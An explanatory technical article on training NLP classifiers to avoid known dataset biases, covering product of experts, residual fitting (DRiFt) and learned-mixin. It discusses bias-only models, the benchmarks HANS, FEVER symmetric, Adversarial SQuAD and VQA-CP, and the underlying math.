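# Training Models to Avoid Known Dataset Biases: Product of Experts, Learned-Mixin and Residual Fitting

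## Dataset biases and the tests that expose them

A dataset bias is a pattern that predicts the labels in a model's training data but may not predict them in other data. It need not involve social prejudice. A model that has learned the pattern scores well on in-distribution test data, which come from the same source as the training data, but often badly on out-of-distribution data, where the pattern no longer holds. Product of experts, residual fitting and learned-mixin are closely related training methods meant to keep a model from relying on a known bias. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) and *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) proposed the approach at about the same time.

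A simple example comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or is neutral to it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset of 570,152 sentence pairs. Crowd workers saw a photo caption and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the false caption in the dataset is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Negating the premise is a quick way to write a false caption, and workers did it often enough that "not", "no", "never" and "nobody" in a hypothesis came to predict contradiction. In other text, a hypothesis containing one of these words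 may not contradict the premise. For example, "I don't love cats" does not contradict "I love dogs", but He and colleagues give this as a pair that NLI models get wrong.

### How a classifier absorbs the pattern

A neural classifier for NLI takes in the two sentences and computes a class score, or logit, for each label. The scores can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps, each meant to lower the average cross-entropy loss. The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so it is near zero when the model was confident and right, and large when it was confident and wrong.

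Suppose that 80 of every 100 training hypotheses containing "not" are contradictions, and the other 20 are split evenly between the other two labels. A model that gives every label a probability of one third has an average loss of 1.10 on these examples. The model can reduce this loss to 0.64 without comparing the hypothesis with its premise, just by giving contradiction a probability of 0.8 whenever "not" appears. When a shortcut is right this often, training puts little pressure on the model to learn anything harder, as McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen argue in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019).

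Besides negation, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found other cues to the label in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment, while modifiers and purpose clauses are associated with neutral. Length is also a cue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral. Some of these patterns may come from the annotators' instructions, which included "There are animals outdoors" as a model answer for a caption about two dogs in a field. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so banning a short list of them would not remove the bias.

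### How strong the biases are

The usual way to measure such a bias is with a partial-input baseline, a classifier given too little of the input to do the task properly. If it still does much better than guessing, the input it is given must contain other cues that predict the label. He et al. trained BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, on SNLI hypotheses without their premises. It reached 61.8% accuracy, against 34.2% for always guessing the most common label. A bag-of-words classifier, which is given both sentences but ignores word order, reached 81.2%. On MNLI, a later and more varied NLI dataset, the same two classifiers scored 52.5% and 66.1%, against 35.4% for the most common label. Gururangan et al. had earlier reached 67.0% on SNLI hypotheses alone with fastText, a much simpler text classifier.

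Only part of the 81.2% is due to bias because, as He and colleagues point out, the words of two sentences carry real information about what the sentences probably mean, even out of order. The hypothesis-only figure is clearer evidence of bias, because the NLI task is to judge the relation between two sentences and this classifier saw only one of them.

### The datasets and their test sets

Research on these methods leans on a handful of training sets, each with a test set in which a known bias stops working.

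**SNLI, MNLI and their hard subsets.** Williams, Nangia and Bowman (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017) collected MNLI's 433,000 pairs in much the same way as SNLI's, but took the premises from ten genres of written and spoken English. Only five genres appear in the training data, so MNLI has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the rest. Gururangan and colleagues made "hard" subsets of the SNLI and MNLI test sets by keeping only the examples their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, 2019) built more hard sets in the same way from MNLI's development data, so evaluating on them avoids the online submission system for the official test sets.

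**HANS** is an NLI test set that targets word overlap. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs in MNLI that support the rule "if all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, answer entailment", and 261 that contradict it. HANS has 30,000 pairs, generated from templates, in which the rule always applies and is wrong half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". Other pairs test narrower versions of the rule, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced") or a complete grammatical unit within it ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept"). HANS combines neutral and contradiction into a single non-entailment label. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right where the rule works,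 but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where it fails. A model can therefore score near 50% overall while relying almost completely on overlap. Crowd workers averaged 76% and linguists 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on both labels, so the difficulty of the sentences does not explain why the models' errors were mostly on non-entailment pairs.

**FEVER and its symmetric test set.** For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia. Other annotators marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not". The team redesigned the interface to discourage this, but the cue remained in the data. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues estimated that a training claim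 containing "did not" has an 83% chance of being refuted. BERT reached 61.7% accuracy from the claims alone, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Knowledge of the world probably explains little of this, because a smaller claim-only model scored 57.3% with pretrained word vectors and still scored 54.1% with random ones. Adding the evidence does improve accuracy. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa scored 61.5% on claims alone and 88.9% with the evidence.

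Schuster and colleagues built a test set in which the claim alone does not predict the label. They took 239 claim–evidence pairs and wrote a second pair for each, with the same label but a contrary fact. For example, the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor", with evidence that he is English, was matched with a claim and evidence that he is American. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs yields two more with the opposite label, for 956 pairs in all. Each claim is then supported once and refuted once, so a claim-only model can do no better than chance. The test set has two versions, and scores are comparable only within a version; *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) evaluates models on both.

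**SQuAD and Adversarial SQuAD.** SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains over 100,000 crowd-written questions about Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a stretch of the passage. Models trained on it tend to pick text near words that appear in the question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, exploited this tendency by adding one distracting sentence to the end of a passage. They altered the names, numbers and adjectives in the question, invented an answer of the right type, joined the two into a statement and had crowd workers correct the grammar. For example, one passage says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. When a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added, a model that had answered correctly chose Jeff Dean instead. AddSent tries several such sentences and keeps the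 one that lowers the model's score most, whereas AddOneSent uses one at random. On AddOneSent, human F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one, fell only from 92.6 to 89.2.

**VQA-CP.** Visual question answering (VQA) models answer questions about photographs. They can often guess the answer from the question alone. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) found that a model with no access to the image scored 43.0% on the VQA v2 dataset, while a basic model that also saw the image scored 51.6%. They then re-split the data by grouping questions by their opening words and their answer ("what color is the", "white") and putting each whole group into either training or test. In version 1 of the resulting dataset, VQA-CP, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test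 set. The mix of images stays the same. Always giving the most common training answer for the question type scores 32.1% on VQA v2 and 8.8% on VQA-CP v2.

The table shows how ordinary models, with no debiasing, fare on each test. All figures are percentages, or F1 points for SQuAD.

| Training data | Out-of-distribution test | Model | In-distribution score | Test score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
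| SNLI | SNLI hard | DIIN, a neural NLI model | 86.5 | 72.7 | Gururangan and colleagues |
| MNLI | MNLI matched hard | DIIN | 77.0 | 64.1 | Gururangan and colleagues |
| MNLI | HANS | BERT | 84.2 | 62.4 | Clark and colleagues |
| FEVER, scored on two labels | FEVER symmetric | BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 | Schuster and colleagues |
| SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD (AddSent) | Average of 16 models | 75.4 | 36.4 | Jia and Liang |
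| VQA v2, or VQA-CP v2 training split | VQA-CP v2 | MCB, winner of a 2016 VQA contest | 59.7 | 36.3 | Agrawal and colleagues |

The sizes of the drops are not comparable across rows, since guessing gives 50% on HANS and FEVER symmetric and far less on the others. Each test also disables only the pattern it was built around, so a model could do well on HANS and still treat "not" as a sign of contradiction.

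### A formal definition

He and colleagues make the idea precise by splitting an input *x* into two parts. One is *b*(*x*), the biased features, such as particular word choices. The other is *g*(*x*), the real signal, here the meanings of the two sentences. They assume that the two parts are independent given the label: for someone who already knows the label *y*, seeing one part gives no further information about the other. The probability of an example in the training data then factors into three terms:

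*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*b*(*x*)) · *p*(*y* | *b*(*x*)) · *p*(*g*(*x*) | *y*)

The first term is how common the biased features are, the second how they relate to the label, and the third how the label relates to the real signal. Write *q* for the same quantities in the test data. The first and third terms can stay as they were, so that *q*(*b*(*x*)) = *p*(*b*(*x*)) and *q*(*g*(*x*) | *y*) = *p*(*g*(*x*) | *y*). Dataset bias is a change in the middle term:

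*q*(*y* | *b*(*x*)) ≠ *p*(*y* | *b*(*x*))

In the negation example, the share of sentences with "not" that are contradictions changes, although people may write "not" as often as before and contradiction still means the same thing. The FEVER symmetric set is built so that this share is exactly one half for every word or phrase.

On this definition, the problem is the relation between feature and label, and whether a pattern counts as a bias depends on where the model will be used. The training data cannot show this, so someone has to supply a guess about *b*(*x*), usually based on how the dataset was made. The independence assumption is also strong, and Clark and colleagues think it will often fail.

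### Why not delete the features or the examples?

Hiding "not" from the model would stop it from using the word as a shortcut, but it would also make "the woman is taking money" and "the woman is not taking money" identical. Clark and colleagues contrast these datasets, whose biased features are essential to the task, with work on fairness, which often aims to remove a feature such as gender from a model's internal representations. A milder form of deletion trains the sentence encoder to discard whatever lets a hypothesis-only classifier succeed. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report that an earlier attempt of this kind lowered accuracy on SNLI hard from 68.9% to 66.3%.

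Another option is to keep the features and drop the biased examples. He and colleagues tested this by removing every training example that a biased classifier got right and training BERT on the rest. Filtering with the hypothesis-only classifier reduced accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set from 90.8% to 71.2%. Filtering with the bag-of-words classifier reduced it to 35.8%, barely above the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

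The most obvious reason is lost data, since a filter that is right about four times in five leaves little to train on. But with the same filter, two weaker models fell to 27.1% and 22.2%, which is worse than guessing, and a shortage of data alone should not cause that. Gururangan et al. had described the likely cause a year earlier. Removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailing pairs, so the model can learn a new false cue that points the other way. The results on HANS fit this account. After bag-of-words filtering, BERT answered non-entailment to almost every pair that tests plain word overlap, the reverse of its usual error. Filtering can work when the filter is exact, but real biases are seldom marked clearly enough for that. He et al. also planted an artificial cue in SNLI, and removing only the examples where the cue revealed the label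 worked better than ordinary training.

One can also add training examples that break the pattern. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, and most of their models then did very well on HANS. This method requires new templates for each known failure, and the improvement did not always generalize. When they left out passive sentences that entail their hypotheses from the added data, BERT scored 0% on such sentences, probably because it had seen so many passive sentences that don't entail their hypotheses.

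The methods of Clark and colleagues and of He and colleagues keep all the features and examples. First they train a bias-only model to predict the label from the suspected biased features alone. Then they train the main model in combination with it, so that the main model gains little from relearning what the bias-only model already predicts. At test time they use only the main model.

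## Product of experts and residual fitting

The simplest way to combine the two models is to multiply their probabilities. Clark and colleagues call this the "bias product". Training goes as follows:

1. Train the bias-only model to predict the label from the suspected biased features, then freeze its parameters.
2. For each training example, compute the probability that each of the two models gives to every label.
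3. For each label, add the logarithms of the two probabilities, and apply softmax to the sums.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the combined probabilities.
5. Update the main model's parameters to lower this loss, and leave the bias-only model as it is.
6. After training, discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

Write *h*(*y*) for the bias-only model's probability for label *y*, *m*(*y*) for the main model's and *c*(*y*) for the combined one. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying, so step 3 amounts to

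*c*(*y*) = *h*(*y*) · *m*(*y*) / Σₖ *h*(*k*) · *m*(*k*)

where the sum runs over all the labels and makes the results add up to one. Suppose a hypothesis contains "not", and the bias-only model gives 0.8 to contradiction and 0.1 each to neutral and entailment. The main model gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The products are 0.16, 0.06 and 0.02, which rescale to 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08. If the correct label is neutral, the loss is still high, although the main model favored neutral, and the main model has to move further toward neutral to bring it down. At test time, only the main model's 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 count.

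The last step is essential because the two models combined are a classifier trained in the usual way on biased data, and this classifier relies on "not" as much as any other. The training is meant to confine that reliance to the biased model.

### Hinton's products of experts

The idea of multiplying models comes from *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002). The experts in that paper are generative models, which give a probability to every possible piece of data, such as an image or a sentence. Such models are usually combined in a mixture, which averages them and so cannot be sharper than the models in it. A product can be much sharper, because one expert is enough to make something improbable. In a model of sentences, for example, one expert could give low probability to sentences whose tenses disagree, and another to sentences that mismatch singular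 and plural. Each expert can give high probability to some bad sentences, provided that the experts do so for different ones.

Rescaling is difficult in Hinton's setting because it requires a sum over all possible images or sentences, and much of the paper is about how to train without computing that sum. A classifier does not have this problem. In NLI, for example, the sum has only three terms. Hinton also trained all the experts together and kept them all, whereas the debiasing methods usually freeze one from the start and discard it after training.

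### Residual fitting is the same objective

He and colleagues start instead from the residual, which is what is left of a target after subtracting a first model's prediction. Their method, DRiFt (short for "Debias by Residual Fitting"), trains a biased classifier and holds it fixed. It then trains a second classifier so that the sum of the two classifiers' scores predicts the label, which means the second only has to supply what the first lacks.

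With cross-entropy loss, this is the bias product. If the biased classifier's score for label *y* is *s*(*y*) and the second classifier's is *d*(*y*), softmax turns the summed scores into probabilities proportional to

exp(*s*(*y*) + *d*(*y*)) = exp(*s*(*y*)) · exp(*d*(*y*))

and the two factors on the right are proportional to *h*(*y*) and *m*(*y*). DRiFt adds raw scores where Clark and colleagues add log-probabilities, but for any one example the two differ only by a constant that is the same for every label, and softmax cancels it. The combined probabilities, the loss and the updates to the main model are therefore identical. In *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) accordingly write both methods as a single objective. Residual fitting is the more general recipe, since one can add scores under other losses too, but the link with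 multiplied probabilities holds only for cross-entropy.

He and colleagues also rearrange the objective in a way that shows what it adds to ordinary training. The logarithm of the combined probability of the correct label is

log *c*(*y*) = log *h*(*y*) + log *m*(*y*) − log Σₖ *h*(*k*) · *m*(*k*)

The first term is fixed because the bias-only model is frozen. Ordinary training maximizes the second term. The third penalizes overlap between the two models' predictions. With the bias-only probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 from above, the sum in the third term is 0.66 if the main model gives the same probabilities, 0.33 if it is uniform, and 0.17 if it gives contradiction 0.1 and splits the rest evenly. The main model does best when it fits the label without repeating the bias-only model's prediction.

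*Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021) describes a similar procedure in terms of gradients. It fits the biased models first, then trains the main model with the negative gradient of their loss as its target. If the biased models give the right answer a probability of 0.9, the main model's target for that answer is only 0.1.

### Where the product comes from

Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. As before, split the input into the biased features *b* and the real signal *g*, and assume that the two are independent given the label. Then:

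*p*(*y* | *b*, *g*) ∝ *p*(*y* | *g*) · *p*(*b* | *y*, *g*)

= *p*(*y* | *g*) · *p*(*b* | *y*)

∝ *p*(*y* | *g*) · *p*(*y* | *b*) / *p*(*y*)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to, as *y* varies". The first line is Bayes' rule with *g* held fixed. The second uses the independence assumption. The third applies Bayes' rule to *p*(*b* | *y*) and drops *p*(*b*), which is the same for every label.

The left-hand side is what an ordinary classifier learns, and the bias-only model estimates *p*(*y* | *b*). One cannot train a model of *p*(*y* | *g*) directly, because deleting the biased features would also damage the meaning. Training the product to match the left-hand side instead leaves *p*(*y* | *g*) for the main model to learn. If the independence assumption is wrong, the main model also has to learn to correct for the error this introduces.

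The formula also divides by *p*(*y*), the overall frequency of each label, because both of the other factors already reflect how common the labels are, and multiplying them counts this information twice. Suppose 70% of examples have the first of two labels, and neither part of the input is informative. Each model should then give the first label a probability of 0.7. Their normalized product gives it 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84, and dividing by the class frequencies brings this back to 0.7.

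Clark and colleagues leave out the label-frequency term, for reasons that depend on the dataset. The labels in MNLI are about equally common, so dividing by their frequencies has little effect. In their question-answering tasks, the label is a position in a passage, and the bias-only model cannot easily learn that some positions are more common overall. In VQA, they want the main model to lose its preference for common answers anyway. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020) keeps the label frequencies as a third factor, both when training the combination and when the main model makes predictions at test time.

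If the *p*(*y*) term is dropped and the labels are not equally common, the main model absorbs the correction and learns to estimate *p*(*y* | *g*) / *p*(*y*). This estimate is right for a test set with equally common labels, but not for one with the same label frequencies as the training data. Researchers working on imbalanced data make the same correction deliberately. As *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) explains, dividing a classifier's probabilities by the training frequencies of the classes gives the probabilities for balanced classes, as long as the original probabilities were accurate.

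### What the main model should converge to

Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, cross-entropy is lowest when the combined probabilities equal the true ones, *p*(*y* | *x*). The bias-only model is fixed, so this determines the best main model, as Xiong and colleagues note:

*m*\*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y* | *x*) / *h*(*y*)

The main model's probabilities are those of an ideal ordinary classifier, divided by the bias-only model's probabilities and rescaled to sum to 1. They equal *p*(*y* | *g*) exactly if the bias-only model is accurate, the labels are balanced and the independence assumption holds.

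Take the hypothesis with "not" again. The word alone makes contradiction 80% likely, and neutral and entailment 10% each. Suppose that the two sentences together make contradiction 60% likely in the training data, neutral 30% and entailment 10%. Dividing the second set of probabilities by the first gives 0.75, 3 and 1, or 0.16, 0.63 and 0.21 after rescaling. The ideal main model therefore predicts neutral. The rest of the input lowers the probability of contradiction from 80% to 60%, so it is evidence against contradiction.

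Neutral is the better answer on data where "not" no longer signals contradiction, but on data like the training set, contradiction would have been right six times in ten. Even an ideal debiased model therefore gives up some in-distribution accuracy. For two equally common labels, Xiong and colleagues prove that the debiased model's answer differs from the best in-distribution answer exactly when the bias-only model gives that best answer a higher probability than the full input warrants. An overconfident bias-only model therefore causes more of these disagreements than an accurate one.

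Researchers working on image classification arrived at the same objective from methods for imbalanced classes, under the name "logit adjustment". In a typical problem, the images show handwritten digits, and each digit usually has its own color. Each pairing of digit and color forms a group, and the aim is high group-balanced accuracy, which is the average of the groups' accuracies. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) first treats the case where the color is known. Its method adds the logarithm of *p*(digit | color), estimated by counting, to the network's scores during training and leaves it out at test time. This is the bias product with a table of frequencies as the bias-only model.

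They prove that the network with the lowest loss maximizes a lower bound on group-balanced accuracy. The proof uses a harder task, in which the model must name both the digit and the color. When all groups count equally, the best strategy for that task is to divide the probability of each digit-color pair by the pair's frequency in the training data. Under their model, the result is the product of a digit factor, which is the network's output, and a color factor. Getting both right can never be more likely than getting the digit right, so accuracy on the harder task is a lower bound on digit accuracy. The proof requires that images within a group look alike in training and test data, and that the network can represent the true probabilities once the adjustment is added. The second requirement holds only if the image's evidence about the digit, beyond the evidence from its color, does not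 depend on the color. This is close to the independence assumption of Clark and colleagues, so the proof does not remove the need for that assumption.

The "logit correction" of Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, adds the logarithm of how often the label and the attribute occur together. This differs from the conditional version only by the logarithm of the attribute's own frequency, which is the same for every label and so cancels in the softmax. Liu and colleagues show that the minimizer of their loss maximizes group-balanced accuracy, assuming that each example has exactly one value of the attribute. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) treats the two methods as closely related. Together they give the product a second justification, in terms of a test score that people report. This justification fits a countable attribute such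 as color better than the loose collection of word choices in an NLI hypothesis.

The analysis so far describes the solution with the lowest possible loss on unlimited data, but training may not reach it. Large networks can often fit their training set completely, and then many different solutions have a loss near zero. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) considers a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on linearly separable data, with a fixed offset added to each class's score. In the limit, the classifier points in the same direction as one trained without offsets, which is the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin. The scores keep growing during training, so a fixed offset matters less and less.

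The theorem does not cover debiasing directly, because in debiasing the offsets vary from example to example and the models are not linear. But a similar fading seems possible in a network trained for long enough, as long as the bias-only model's probabilities stay away from zero. Liu and colleagues are more optimistic, pointing out that the correction requires a larger margin on examples from rare groups, because the correct label's score must exceed the others by an extra amount before the loss becomes small. But that extra amount is also fixed, so it too shrinks relative to the scores as they keep growing. Training time may therefore matter more than the formula for the optimum suggests. He and colleagues found that their debiased models converged slowly, and they trained BERT for eight epochs (passes through the data) instead of four and their smaller models for 80 instead of 30.

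### How the updates change

The effect on individual updates is easier to see. In ordinary training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the main model's score for a label is the model's probability for that label, minus one if the label is correct. With the product, the combined probability takes the place of the main model's own:

gradient for label *k* = *c*(*k*) − 1 if *k* is the correct label, and *c*(*k*) otherwise

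Training moves each score opposite to its gradient, so a negative gradient raises the score. Suppose the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each, while the main model has learned nothing yet and gives each label one third. The combined probabilities are then 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

| Training method and correct label | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment |
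|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, contradiction correct | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Ordinary training, neutral correct | +0.33 | −0.67 | +0.33 |
| Product, contradiction correct (the bias is right) | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Product, neutral correct (the bias is wrong) | +0.90 | −0.95 | +0.05 |

In ordinary training, the gradient on the correct label's score is −0.67. Here it is −0.10 when the bias is right and −0.95 when the bias is wrong, so the main model learns mostly from the examples that the bias gets wrong.

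The effect is clearer when the gradients are summed over many examples. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain "not", of which 90 are contradictions, five neutral and five entailments, matching the bias-only model's probabilities. In ordinary training, the gradients on the contradiction score add up to 90 × (−0.67) + 10 × 0.33, or about −57, and the model quickly learns to associate "not" with contradiction. With the product, they add up to 90 × (−0.10) + 10 × 0.90 = 0, and the totals for neutral and entailment are also zero. The word by itself therefore produces no net update to the main model, which can learn from these examples only through how they differ.

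This cancellation depends on accurate bias-only probabilities. If only 80 of the 100 were contradictions, the total would be +10, and the main model would learn to treat "not" as evidence against contradiction.

The product can also undo a bias the main model has already learned. If the main model also gives contradiction 0.90, the combined probability rises to 0.994, and the total over the original 100 examples is about +9.4. Training then lowers the contradiction score until the main model stops responding to the word. He et al. call this "unlearning". When both models are confident in the same label on an example, their overlap penalty reverses the usual direction of the update.

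A product of experts differs from reweighting, which gives each example's whole loss a larger or smaller weight. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) uses the name for a reweighting method. The method divides each example's loss by a power of the bias-only model's highest probability, whichever label that probability belongs to, and never multiplies the two models' probabilities. If the bias-only model assigns 0.90 to contradiction, the example gets the same low weight whether or not contradiction is the correct label. The method therefore gives low weight to examples that the bias-only model gets confidently wrong, which a product of experts emphasizes. Its results are not evidence about products of experts, and the paper labels its comparison of different weighting strengths as "simulated".

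### When the bias explains nothing, or everything

He et al. and Karimi Mahabadi et al. both work out the two extreme cases. If the bias-only model is uniform, it multiplies every label's probability by the same number, so the main model trains as usual. If it gives the correct label a probability of one, the combined probability is also one whatever the main model does. The loss and its gradient are then zero, so the main model learns nothing from the example. The main model can still learn from an example that the bias-only model gets right with less certainty, such as the one in the table with a probability of 0.90.

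He and colleagues tested the range between these extremes by adding the name of a label and the word "and" to the start of every SNLI hypothesis, as in "contradiction and ...". In the training and development data, the named label was correct at a set rate and random otherwise. In the test data it was always random, so a model that relied on it would do badly. The bias-only model was a BERT classifier that saw the whole hypothesis. They chose it to imitate the common situation in which a researcher suspects that the hypothesis contains a bias but does not know what it is.

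BERT and two smaller NLI models, Decomposable Attention and ESIM, were each trained with and without DRiFt. With ordinary training, mild leaks did little harm, but accuracy fell sharply once the leak rate passed 60%. At 90% it was about 20 points lower than with no leak, though BERT lost slightly less than the other two. The models trained with DRiFt lost at most about 5 points.

However, the debiased models started out less accurate. Some of what a hypothesis-only classifier learns is useful, and debiasing discourages the main model from learning it along with the leaked label. He and colleagues consider an ideal biased classifier that predicts the label with certainty on every example with a deliberate leak and is uniform on all the others. With this classifier, DRiFt would be equivalent to the exact filtering mentioned earlier, which removes only the leaked examples and outperformed ordinary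 training. Even this filtering lost accuracy at high leak rates because few examples were left. No real classifier could match the ideal one from the leaked word alone, since the word is the same whether it was inserted deliberately or at random. The comparison therefore shows how much a more precise bias-only model could help, but not that one that good can be built.

At a leak rate of 100%, every method did no better than guessing. With ordinary training, nothing in the data distinguishes the leaked label from a real reason for the answer. With DRiFt, the bias-only model is right about every training example, so the main model receives no gradient. He et al. conclude that a bias this strong calls for more information, such as newly collected or altered examples. The product can only make better use of exceptions to the bias that are already in the data.

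### Training both models together

The method so far finishes training the bias-only model before starting on the main one. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train both at once. They attach the bias-only model to the main model as a small branch, which may share some of the main model's layers, such as the encoder that turns a sentence into numbers. At each training step, the bias-only model's own loss trains the branch, and the loss on the product trains the main model.

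Gradients from the bias-only loss do not update the shared layers. If they did, the encoder would learn to make cues like "not" easier to detect, and the main model would receive those clearer cues too. The bias-only branch can therefore use only the features the encoder learns for the main model.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues recommend joint training mainly for convenience, and report results similar to those of Clark and colleagues' two-stage version. The bias-only model changes throughout joint training, which makes its influence harder to study, so Xiong and colleagues restricted their analysis to two-stage methods. Researchers can also check a frozen bias-only model, as used in two-stage training, before relying on it.

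Joint training matters more when the "bias-only" model can see the whole input. In their 2020 paper, Clark and colleagues paired the main model with a smaller model rather than one restricted to known biased features. When they trained the smaller model first and froze it, the main model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance. They think the smaller model had learned much of the real task, so the main model avoided learning those parts. They therefore trained the two together, with a loss on their combined prediction and a small additional loss on the smaller model.

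### Several biases at once

A dataset can have more than one known bias, and the product extends to any number of bias-only models. With *K* of them, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use

*c*(*y*) ∝ *m*(*y*) · *h*₁(*y*) · *h*₂(*y*) · … · *h*_K(*y*)

which again means adding up log-probabilities. They could have given all the biased features to a single classifier, but they wanted to avoid learning relations between the features. A classifier that sees both the words of the hypothesis and their overlap with the premise could begin to work out how the two sentences relate, which is the main model's job. They tried the product on MNLI with a hypothesis-only model and another based on word overlap and sentence structure. BERT improved on the test sets for both biases, by 1.1 points on MNLI hard and 6.2 on HANS.

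The derivation from Bayes' rule still holds if the *K* sets of biased features and the signal are all independent of one another given the label. The class-frequency correction then becomes division by *p*(*y*) to the power *K*, so if the labels are unbalanced, omitting it does more harm with each added model.

Overlapping bias-only models cause a similar problem. Suppose two both respond to "not", and each correctly gives contradiction 0.90 and the other labels 0.05. Their product gives contradiction 0.994, although only 90% of the examples are contradictions. To correct this, the main model would, by the formula for the optimum, give contradiction a probability of just 0.03 when "not" appears. It would have learned to treat the word as evidence against contradiction rather than to ignore it. This may have done little harm on MNLI, because words in the hypothesis and overlap with the premise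 are fairly different kinds of information.

Using the same model twice is equivalent to squaring its probabilities. More generally, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raise the bias-only probabilities to a power when they train models on SNLI and test them on other NLI datasets, because these datasets share SNLI's biases to different degrees. An exponent below one weakens the debiasing, and an exponent above one strengthens it. They chose the exponent for each dataset using labeled examples from that dataset, which is impossible without knowing where the model will be used.

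## Building the bias-only model

The main model unlearns only what the bias-only model predicts, so the method is limited by how well the bias-only model captures the bias. The training data alone cannot determine what the bias-only model should learn. *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi et al., 2022) proves this by constructing two families of problems that can produce exactly the same training data. In each family, one classifier is right 90% of the time however the bias changes, but any classifier that beats chance throughout one family does worse than chance somewhere in the other. Anyone building a bias-only model therefore has to start with a suspicion about the data and make it precise.

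### Ways to encode a suspicion

If the suspected bias is in one part of the input, the bias-only model can be a partial-input baseline, such as the hypothesis-only BERT of He and colleagues. For FEVER, Xiong and colleagues combine the claim's word vectors into a single vector and classify that. For VQA-CP, Clark and colleagues give the bias-only model only the question's type, one of 65, instead of the whole question. A partial-input model can pick up any cue in its part of the input, including cues nobody has named, but not relations between the two parts, such as word overlap.

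For overlap, researchers build the features by hand. Clark and colleagues' bias-only model for HANS is a linear classifier with five features:

- whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise
- whether all its words occur in the premise
- what share of its words do
- the average distance between the words of one sentence and their nearest matches in the other, measured with word vectors
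- the largest of those distances

They also force the model to give neutral and contradiction equal probability, so that it concentrates on telling entailment from non-entailment. They weight the training examples so that entailment and non-entailment count equally, because otherwise the model would also learn which is more common. The hand-built version by He and colleagues includes the overlapping and non-overlapping words themselves, whether "not" or "n't" appears, and the difference in length between the sentences.

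The bias-only model can be any kind of predictor, so it can also capture suspected biases that are less direct. On SQuAD, the worry is that models pick text near words from the question. Clark and colleagues score each sentence of the passage by how well its words match the question, using TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight. Every word in a sentence gets the same score, so this model can rank sentences but cannot locate the answer within one.

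Clark and colleagues also made TriviaQA-CP from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with passages that contain the answers. One version leaves all questions about people out of the training data and tests only on those; another does the same with places. A model trained without questions about places may learn that place names are never the answer. The bias-only model here gets only the tags that an existing program assigns to names in the passage, such as "person" or "location". With a product of experts, exact-match accuracy rose from 41.2% to 44.4% on places, but only from 39.7% to 40.6% on people. The researchers suggest that the gain on people was small because the main model had trouble telling people from organizations and other groups, and so had learned little bias against people as answers.

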